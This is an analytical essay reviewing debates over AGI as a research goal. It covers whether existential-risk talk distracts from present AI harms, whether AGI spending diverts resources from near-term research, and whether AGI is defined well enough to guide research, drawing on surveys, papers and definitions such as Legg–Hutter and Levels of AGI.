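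Participants were also more concerned about immediate risks to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though they were supposing that the harm had occurred. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room above "very bad", or people don't take questions about extinction quite literally.

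*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI, while talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public for long. If talk of extinction affects people so little, it is hard to see how it could make them less concerned about other harms.

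### What a survey can't show

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the result as showing that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

A survey participant can rate bias, job losses and extinction all as serious concerns, but a legislator with limited time has to choose which to address. The survey questions also name immediate harms, which reminds participants of problems they might otherwise never have thought of. That makes the survey a poor test of whether extinction stories crowd other stories out of the news. The control group had also presumably heard plenty about AI catastrophe before 2024, so the comparison measures the effect of five more headlines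 rather than years of them.

Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public. Researchers choosing a topic, foundations choosing whom to fund and legislators drafting a bill may respond differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanize AI, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's finding with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. The review treats the survey result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

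The evidence on institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a check that Erich Grunewald made in 2023, after existential risk had become a regular news topic. Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady, and organizations working on present harms were still getting funding. A sharp drop in either would have suggested that existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms, so the lack of one is some evidence against that. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in nearly everything about AI, and we can't tell from these figures how much more attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

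The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics, since it emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think one should expect this of an international meeting, just as climate summits deal with global warming before habitat loss. That explains the choice of topic well enough, but ministers still spent much of the summit on AI's future risks.

### The distraction argument, step by step

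Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, also tried to put the argument into a form that one can check. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) Their version goes:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
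   - it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

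Funding for generative AI did rise, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. This seems right, and extra investment could in any case pay for work on present problems.

They point out that academics, politicians and others signed the extinction statement along with executives, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions without talk of extinction. But those industries played down the dangers of their products, so the comparison can explain why executives have influence, but not why AI executives used theirs to warn people.

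They see little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. Google's chief executive, for instance, called biased images from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a public embarrassment, and its response is little evidence of what its lobbyists bring up in private. This is the weakest part of their reply, and it concerns the effect that Nature's editors and Hanna and Bender care about most.

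Their evidence on politicians is much better. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians acted on present harms, but they don't rule out the claim that politicians would have done more without the talk of AGI.

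Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because interest in a large risk can lead people to notice smaller ones. They accept that there can be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias may want to put effort into cleaning up training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

They conclude overall that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is fair if that isn't taken to mean "false". The conclusion also applies only to the argument they reconstructed. Grosz said nothing about investment or self-regulation, and a critic could drop all four claimed effects and still argue that newspapers have limited space.

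### Whether the two concerns need the same remedies

If present and future harms called for the same measures, it would matter less which of them got the attention. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar case. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies and research directions, because those constrain what anyone can do later, and that people worried about the present can use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

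In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) think that dividing concerns about AI into "near-term" and "long-term" causes some of the trouble. They separate four questions that these labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. An issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. For example, biased software that exists today could entrench an inequality for generations, and a researcher who uses only the two categories may miss it.

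They also show how the two sides misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now. Dafoe and Russell's reply could also be made to Grosz's forecast.

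*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. On that view, people who work on present harms are also working on existential risk.

The two camps could support some of the same practical measures for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* borrows a term from law for this kind of bargain, an "incompletely theorized agreement". In TIME in 2023, for example, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan proposed independent audits of AI labs. Audits have already exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan thought they could also catch a system that was subverting human control. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for companies to document their training data and model designs, which would help auditors looking for either problem. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused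 on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, recommends changing the field's norms so that more AI researchers care about social effects at all, which is close to the aim of Grosz's ethics program.

The overlap between concern about AGI and concern about present harms has limits. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who cowrote "Stochastic Parrots," agreed with the pause letter about watermarks but thought its talk of digital minds did harm. Laws also have to specify which systems they cover. Newsom vetoed the California bill partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked the risks of smaller, specialized ones. A diagnostic program trained mostly on men's medical records could easily be too small for such a law to cover.

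## Does the pursuit of AGI take money and people from other AI research?

Grosz said that thinking about AGI was not the best use of our resources, and the resource she named was our intelligence. Since 2018, the pursuit of AGI has also used a great deal of money, computing power and trained researchers. Critics say it takes these from more useful AI research.

The pursuit of AGI takes money and people from other AI research only if they would otherwise have gone there. A company that spends $100 on AGI has not necessarily taken $100 from research on medical software, because it might otherwise have paid the money to its shareholders. Work on AGI may also produce methods or tools that other research can use.

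### When near-term work loses

Spending on AGI may take money from near-term work, but it may also produce near-term benefits. It sets near-term work back only if the money taken would have produced more near-term benefit than the AGI spending does.

In a hypothetical example where $100 is spent on AGI and *f* is 0.10, near-term work misses out on $10, and the other $90 would have gone elsewhere. If *s* is 0.05, near-term work gets $5 of benefit back and ends up $5 worse off. If *s* is 0.20, it gets $20 back and ends up $10 better off.

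AGI companies can also harm other AI research without taking any of its funding. If they bid up the price of chips, a university laboratory can afford fewer of them. We can count this as a reduction in *s*, which could then be negative.

The condition compares AGI spending with what the spenders would otherwise have done, but "the best use of our resources" suggests a stricter comparison, with what they could have done. If someone could have put the whole $100 into near-term work, AGI spending helps that work more only if *s* is greater than 1. In the second example, near-term work gets $20 of benefit from the AGI spending but would have had $100 from a direct grant. So someone can consistently believe that AGI companies have helped near-term research and that a government with $100 to spend on near-term research should not give it to those companies.

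### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to the think tank Brookings. It is hard to know how much of this counts as AGI spending, because the same data centers also run email, online shops and today's chatbots.

Very little of the money could have gone to academic projects. Investors provide it because they expect a return, and they would not expect one from a study of how diagnostic software treats older patients. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, asked whether investors would get skittish "without a fantastical goal on the horizon". If so, *f* is close to zero for their money, because they would move it out of AI once AGI was no longer the goal.

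But a small share of a huge sum can be a lot of money for universities. In 2021, US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount Alphabet had spent on DeepMind two years earlier. Even if *f* were only 0.01, near-term work could be missing out on $6.5 billion of the $650 billion, more than four times what those agencies allocated. Whether it loses overall still depends on *s*, which applies to the same $650 billion.

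Near-term work also includes companies' improvements to their existing products, and here *f* is probably higher. A manager choosing between training a larger model and making the current one more reliable on medical questions is dividing a single budget.

### Researchers and computing

If an investor hadn't put a million dollars into an AGI company, the money might have gone into property. If the company hadn't hired a machine learning researcher, that person would probably still be doing machine learning, at a university or on some product. So *f* is likely to be much higher for people than for money.

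In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented how far people and computing power had moved to industry. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning, which uses large neural networks and is behind most recent progress in AI. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold after 2006. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Academics using Canada's national computing platform wanted 25 times as many graphics chips as in 2013, but the platform could meet only a fifth of the demand.

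These figures are old, and they cover industry as a whole, not just the companies pursuing AGI. Companies also hired AI researchers to work on search ranking and speech recognition. Researchers were already leaving universities before DeepMind existed, so the pursuit of AGI can't be the only cause.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a newer study based on a large database of publications, also finds that many of the best researchers moved to industry over the past decade, especially to the major technology firms. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to go. Their research afterwards tended to be less novel and to have less impact. That could mean that companies waste talent, but companies also keep some of their best results secret, and publications alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

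More and more AI researchers work for companies, partly because the machines they need are easier to get there, according to a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). They would still have this reason to move if the field gave up AGI as a goal, since studying the mistakes of large language models also takes a lot of computing power. Large training runs need engineers to deal with hardware failures, and many university groups have no such engineers.

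Some recent hiring is more clearly about AGI. In August 2025, Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that every technology giant was racing to reach AGI first, and that some, like Meta, were offering AI researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million. New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) reprints long extracts. A university can't match those bonuses, and neither can a company that makes software for hospitals. But the people who get such offers are a tiny fraction of the field, and many already worked at other AI companies.

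### Has AI research become narrower?

If the pursuit of AGI draws researchers toward one approach, the range of topics in AI research should shrink. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Klinger and colleagues, tested this by analyzing the text of papers in a popular online preprint archive. It found that the variety of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range than academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers tended to specialize in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and to do less work on other methods, AI's social and ethical implications, and applications in fields like health.

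This is the best evidence here that near-term work loses out, because it identifies which kinds of research company researchers neglect. But "stagnated" is a weaker claim than "shrank", and deep learning isn't the same as AGI research. A company that only wanted to sell more advertising would also have had reason to specialize in deep learning in 2020.

AAAI's panel gives evidence on both sides. It reports that ethics and safety, AI for social good, and sustainability have become central themes at all the major AI conferences, which is evidence against the idea that the field has no room for them. But it also describes formal reasoning, where a program's conclusions are guaranteed to follow from what it starts with, as much less in vogue than generative AI. Formal reasoning has become less fashionable despite its obvious near-term uses, such as helping engineers check that computer chips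 and safety-critical software do what they should.

The panel also surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. According to Schmidt and Xu, more than three-quarters of the respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. If most researchers shared that doubt in 2025, most of them probably used these approaches for reasons other than a belief in AGI. Those who control the funding may have had different beliefs.

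In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) favor many specific goals over a single one, and treat falling diversity as a possible sign that the field has adopted a goal because of luck or incentives. Their historical example is the decades in which the field neglected deep learning while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. That expensive mistake did not depend on pursuing AGI, since expert systems were about as narrow as AI gets. The example is a good argument for variety, but it suggests that the field can lose variety whatever its goal is.

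### What AlphaFold shows

Both sides can cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether anyone can predict the shapes instead. Entrants receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and judges compare the predictions with the experimental results.

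DeepMind began working on protein structure prediction in 2016, after AlphaGo's victory at Go. An early version of AlphaFold won a contest for predicting protein structures in 2018, but its predictions were still too rough for many purposes. The team rebuilt the system, and in the 2020 contest its median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

The new version looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues, predicts where the atoms are, and estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades and put in a public database. In 2021, DeepMind released the code and, with the European Bioinformatics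 Institute, opened a free database of predictions. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

People who think AGI is a poor goal can cite AlphaFold as the kind of research they want. The result is very narrow, and the team had a specific problem, good public data and a fair test of success, none of which required a definition of AGI. Defenders of AGI can reply that DeepMind existed because its founders wanted to build AGI. That ambition attracted researchers and investors, and then Google, which bought the company in 2014 and paid for years of research that made little money. On this view, the team that built AlphaFold would not have existed without that ambition.

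The people who built AlphaFold were trying to predict protein structures, so it is not strictly a spillover from AGI research. Its network relies on attention, which today's language models also use. But the transformer, the best-known design based on attention, came from Google researchers working in 2017 on translation, another specific task. The defenders' argument is therefore mainly about money and people. They argue that an AGI company paid for near-term work that nobody else would have paid for, or not as soon.

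That is plausible but hard to check. In 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built a similar system nearly as accurate as AlphaFold, so a university group could do this kind of work. But DeepMind had already shown that the problem was solvable and outlined its method, and nobody knows how long Baker's group would have taken otherwise.

We also can't calculate *s* from AlphaFold alone. We would have to divide the near-term benefits of all AGI spending by the total spent, including the money that went to little-known projects. That average could be low despite one great success. But if we accept that AGI's appeal brought in the money for AlphaFold, *s* is not zero.

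### What general models deliver in use

Technology companies also help other research in more everyday ways. Facebook developed PyTorch and Google developed TensorFlow, and academics widely use both software tools to build neural networks. Meta has also published trained language models that researchers can study without paying to train their own.

Whether these count as returns on AGI spending depends on what we count as AGI spending. If it includes every new data center, the returns should include the chatbots that run in them. Someone who says that companies would have built language models anyway, for profit, can leave out the chatbots, but should then leave out most of the $650 billion too. Using the wide definition for the costs and the narrow one for the benefits, or the reverse, is an easy mistake to make.

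On the wide definition, the returns include whatever people get done with today's AI tools. In software development, where these tools are unusually good, the returns are real but smaller than the enthusiasm suggests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of the AI tools they used. It estimates that tools for completing a line of code increased commits, the changes that developers save to a project, by 40%. Interactive agents, which write code under a developer's direction, brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

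The gains were much smaller at later stages. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers who didn't. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low, so faster coding helps little unless people also get through more of the work that still depends on them.

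So an estimate of *s* based on the amount of code would be much too high, at least for apps. But marketplace data leave out software that people write for themselves. A hospital researcher who uses such software to finish an analysis in a day instead of a week has benefited, though nothing appears in an app store. That kind of benefit may matter more than downloads for the effect on near-term research, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure it.

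### The United States and China

Schmidt and Xu's op-ed is mostly about competition between the United States and China. They argued that Silicon Valley is so enamored with AGI that it is missing crucial opportunities to use existing technology, and that the United States therefore risks falling behind China. They wrote that Chinese companies were putting AI into the superapp WeChat, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances, and that villages were holding competitions for farmers to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt has also said that AGI would solve climate change, but he and Xu thought that careful use of existing models could already achieve many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care.

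China's official policy fits this picture quite well. In August 2025, the State Council (2025), China's executive branch, published its "AI Plus" plan, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its farming section covers crop breeding, drones and agricultural robots. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Xu noted that the plan does not mention AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) adds that most of the influential policy advisers in China were not convinced that AGI was imminent.

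But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't mention AGI either, as CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) notes with approval. If leaving the term out of a national plan is evidence of a practical outlook, the American and Chinese governments both had one that summer. Schmidt and Xu are contrasting American AI companies with the Chinese government, and the contrast between American and Chinese companies is weaker.

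Several Chinese companies want AGI too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said on the same podcast that DeepSeek's founder believes in it much as Sam Altman does. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in AGI development and plans to at least double the size of every department, and that its competitor Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock listing on the same goal. The chief AI scientist at Tencent, which makes WeChat, told an audience in Beijing that he wants to establish a long-term AGI organization in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

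The government has since moved a little in the same direction. Its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is mainly about putting AI to productive use, but it also includes a new call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which may be less ambitious. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that the call takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

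China is more useful as evidence about *f*, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get. When the number of chips is fixed, any chip used to serve customers can't be used for research. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* that present uses were taking computing away from research on future models. OpenAI, he said, devotes a massive amount of computing to next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". An American company in the same position can buy more chips, at least until chips or electricity run short for everyone.

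The shortage also makes it hard to draw lessons for the United States. Brookings attributes China's interest in efficient models and wide adoption partly to its limited access to computing and capital. Chinese companies might spend as American ones do if they could. Schmidt and Xu showed that China was spreading AI widely, but they gave no figures on whether this had made Chinese hospitals or farms more productive than American ones.

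CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agrees with Schmidt that the American pursuit of AGI through large language models distracts companies from practical applications. But it argues that China is pursuing practical AI and AGI together, and by several routes. Some prominent Chinese scientists think embodied AI, meaning systems that act in the physical world and learn from it, is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. A factory robot would then do useful work while collecting data that AGI researchers want. If they are right, it makes little sense to count the robot's cost as money taken from near-term work, because the same money pays for both.

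## Is AGI defined well enough to guide research?

People disagree about what AGI is, which is partly why it is hard to say what companies spend on it. The disagreement also makes it hard for researchers who want to build AGI to decide what to work on. A researcher predicting the shapes of proteins can check a prediction against an experiment, but one who gets a program to play an unfamiliar game may have no agreed way to tell whether AGI is any closer. The guidance claim, that AGI is too vague or contested to guide research, rests on this difficulty.

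Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues make the fullest case for this claim in a paper against treating AGI as a north-star goal, which they presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. They don't define AGI, because their point is that people dispute its definition. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

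### The six traps

One trap is the illusion of consensus that Mitchell described to Hendrix. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare AGI with privacy, another contested idea, and cite an argument that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt as technology changes. So they don't object to disagreement about AGI as such, but they worry that the word hides it.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" lists "supercharging bad science" as one of the traps of pursuing AGI. One group of researchers reported that its model could link specific objects with a more general visual context, and took this as evidence of "imagination" without considering whether the model was doing anything like human imagination. A vague goal makes such claims easier to make, because almost any result can count as a step toward it.

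Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical although it involves political, social or ethical choices. For example, Warne and Burningham argued in 2019 for a purely statistical definition of intelligence because different cultures define intelligence differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think intelligence is more like health. Calling someone healthy partly means that their condition is desirable, and we can't use statistics to decide what is desirable.

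In a "goal lottery", a field adopts goals because of luck or incentives, regardless of their merits. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, because high rankings bring money and reputation. These scores are often a poor guide to how well a system works in use, for instance because the test problems may have leaked into its training data.

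Developers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term is a play on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from doing many tasks to handling many kinds of data. In an example they borrow from Gebru and Torres, engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but they can't do that for a system whose makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment.

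The last trap, normalized exclusion, is to leave most people and disciplines out of setting the goals. Face recognition software of the kind that Google, Apple and Meta use has mistaken Black people for gorillas, and was still doing so more than eight years after the problem first became public. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI makes exclusion worse, because its developers promise a system for everyone while a few rich companies decide what it should do.

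All of these traps can occur in research on narrow AI, such as face recognition, and people can chase benchmark scores in translation too. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AGI makes the traps worse, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support mainly with reasoning and examples. They don't compare research aimed at AGI with research aimed at something else to see which goes wrong more often. Their reasoning is convincing for the illusion of consensus, since people use "AGI" for very different things. It is less convincing for exclusion, since large language models would cost as much to train even if the concept of AGI didn't exist.

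### What they recommend instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language. They think vagueness allows "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers work toward their own version of a goal while outsiders assume that the system achieves a different one. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot "understands" medical questions may think it can identify patients who need to go to hospital.

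They also want the field to have many goals and many ways of reaching them, which would mean spreading computing power more evenly among lines of research. And they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the people a system will affect, and the workers who label its training data.

The three recommendations would fit Grosz's software for coordinating the care of sick children quite well, but they are harder to apply to basic research. A scientist who wants to know how machines could learn from fewer examples may have no particular user in mind, and could reasonably say it is too early to pick one.

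### A definition in one formula

If AGI is too vague, an obvious remedy is to define it precisely. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, tried to do this for intelligence a few years before he helped to found DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from experts and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

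Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
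- V(μ, π) is the total reward that we should expect the agent to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

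An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent gets about a thousand times as much credit for doing well in the simpler one. Deep Blue would score very low because it gets a lot of reward in chess but hardly any elsewhere. A crude program that just records which actions led to reward would score higher, as we'd want from a measure of generality, because it would do a little better than chance in a huge number of environments.

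Legg and Hutter weight the environments this way because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect simple patterns do well in simple environments, so the weighting gives them higher scores. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

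The formula has two drawbacks as a guide to research. First, nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute an agent's score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the quest for generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress, but they acknowledged that it isn't straightforward to build a practical test from this one. Second, the formula defines "more intelligent" but not AGI, because it doesn't specify a score that would count as AGI. Legg and Hutter didn't know how high a human would score, and thought it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the formula to define "more intelligent", treating progress in AI as an increase in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

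Legg and Hutter describe their measure, universal intelligence, as objective and not tied to any particular culture or species. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it as an example of presuming value-neutrality, because it doesn't examine the social goals and values behind the definition. They don't analyze the formula, but it also contains choices. It gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe, so a machine gets almost no credit for being useful on a hospital ward, which takes vastly more bits to describe than a coin-guessing game. Legg and Hutter concede that measuring program length on a different kind of computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. The formula also gives an environment that rewards cruelty as much weight as an equally complex one that rewards kindness.

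I don't think the last point is a fault in a measure. A car's horsepower doesn't depend on where anyone drives it. But a field that adopts the measure as its goal makes a value judgement, that it should maximize the ability to achieve any goal at all. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a good objection to universal intelligence as a research goal, but a much weaker one to it as a theory.

### Levels instead of a finish line

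Legg later helped with a more practical approach. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should be about:

1. what a system can do, and not how it does it (so consciousness is beside the point);
2. both how many tasks it can do and how well it does them;
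3. mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones;
4. what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use;
5. tasks that people actually value;
6. the path to AGI, and not a single endpoint.

"Levels of AGI" rates systems separately for performance and generality. The performance levels above the lowest compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as those who can write English when the task is writing English.

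| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

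Morris and colleagues sort general AI systems into levels by how well they perform on most mental tasks. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and rated no general system higher. ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple programs, but not at most other tasks.

The levels can settle some arguments. Two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI in 2023 may find that one means "Emerging" and the other means "Exceptional", roughly the level where Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's definition. The levels also address Grosz's complaint that the Turing test gives no guide to gradual progress.

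But Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count, or how many of them a system has to master. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either. They deliberately proposed no benchmark, because they thought one would need many more perspectives than theirs and would have to keep changing. Without a list of tasks, two laboratories could apply "the 90th percentile on most mental tasks" to the same system and get different results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, tries to fill the gap with a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

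### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent. One version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten categories from the rest. Each category counts for 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

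| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
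| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This is the best answer so far to the guidance claim, because the definition's table shows researchers specific goals to work on, such as giving models a long-term memory. Both models scored zero at storing new long-term memories, so they couldn't keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They add that developers disguise it by letting models consult very long records of a conversation, which is expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

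The total is much less informative. If the first three abilities counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%, and if the three kinds of memory counted double, it would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile because a system could score 90% in total with no long-term memory. The tests are descriptions of tasks with examples, so different people can also grade the same system differently.

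*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions, reasonably argues that the psychological theory gives the definition some stability, because people who want to declare that AGI has arrived can't revise the theory. It adds that they can still choose how to adapt the human tests to machines and how to add up the results.

### Would a better definition help?

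Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address the objection, which they call the alternative view, that AGI is a good north-star goal and researchers can avoid the traps by defining it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of consensus, since the levels come with an explicit discussion of what people disagree about. They also say they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps. But they reject the alternative view for three reasons.

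Their first reason is that it conflicts with their recommendations. People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the whole field, and a field with one vision has fewer and less specific goals. This is a good argument against AGI as everyone's goal, but not against AGI as one goal among many. Someone who favors many goals should presumably let some laboratories pursue AGI. The argument also doesn't show that a goal can't be both general and specific, since Hendrycks and colleagues derived a specific research problem from a general definition.

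They also argue that however well anyone defines AGI, the word's cultural significance makes it harder to distinguish hype from reality. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound good for almost everything, so people can project a utopia or a catastrophe onto AGI and use it to ask for more power or money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly says the term became central to AI companies' marketing. This may well be right, but it is an objection to the word, and it would mostly disappear if a laboratory worked on exactly the same problems and called them "the ten abilities".

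The remaining reason is that technology should benefit people, and that researchers lose sight of people's needs when they pursue AGI. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it at least as much. They can correctly reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or scholars. But those checks work because someone has specified the patients and the need, and a defender of AGI can be specific too. OpenAI would also say that it is building AGI to benefit people, so the argument should be about whether AGI will benefit them.

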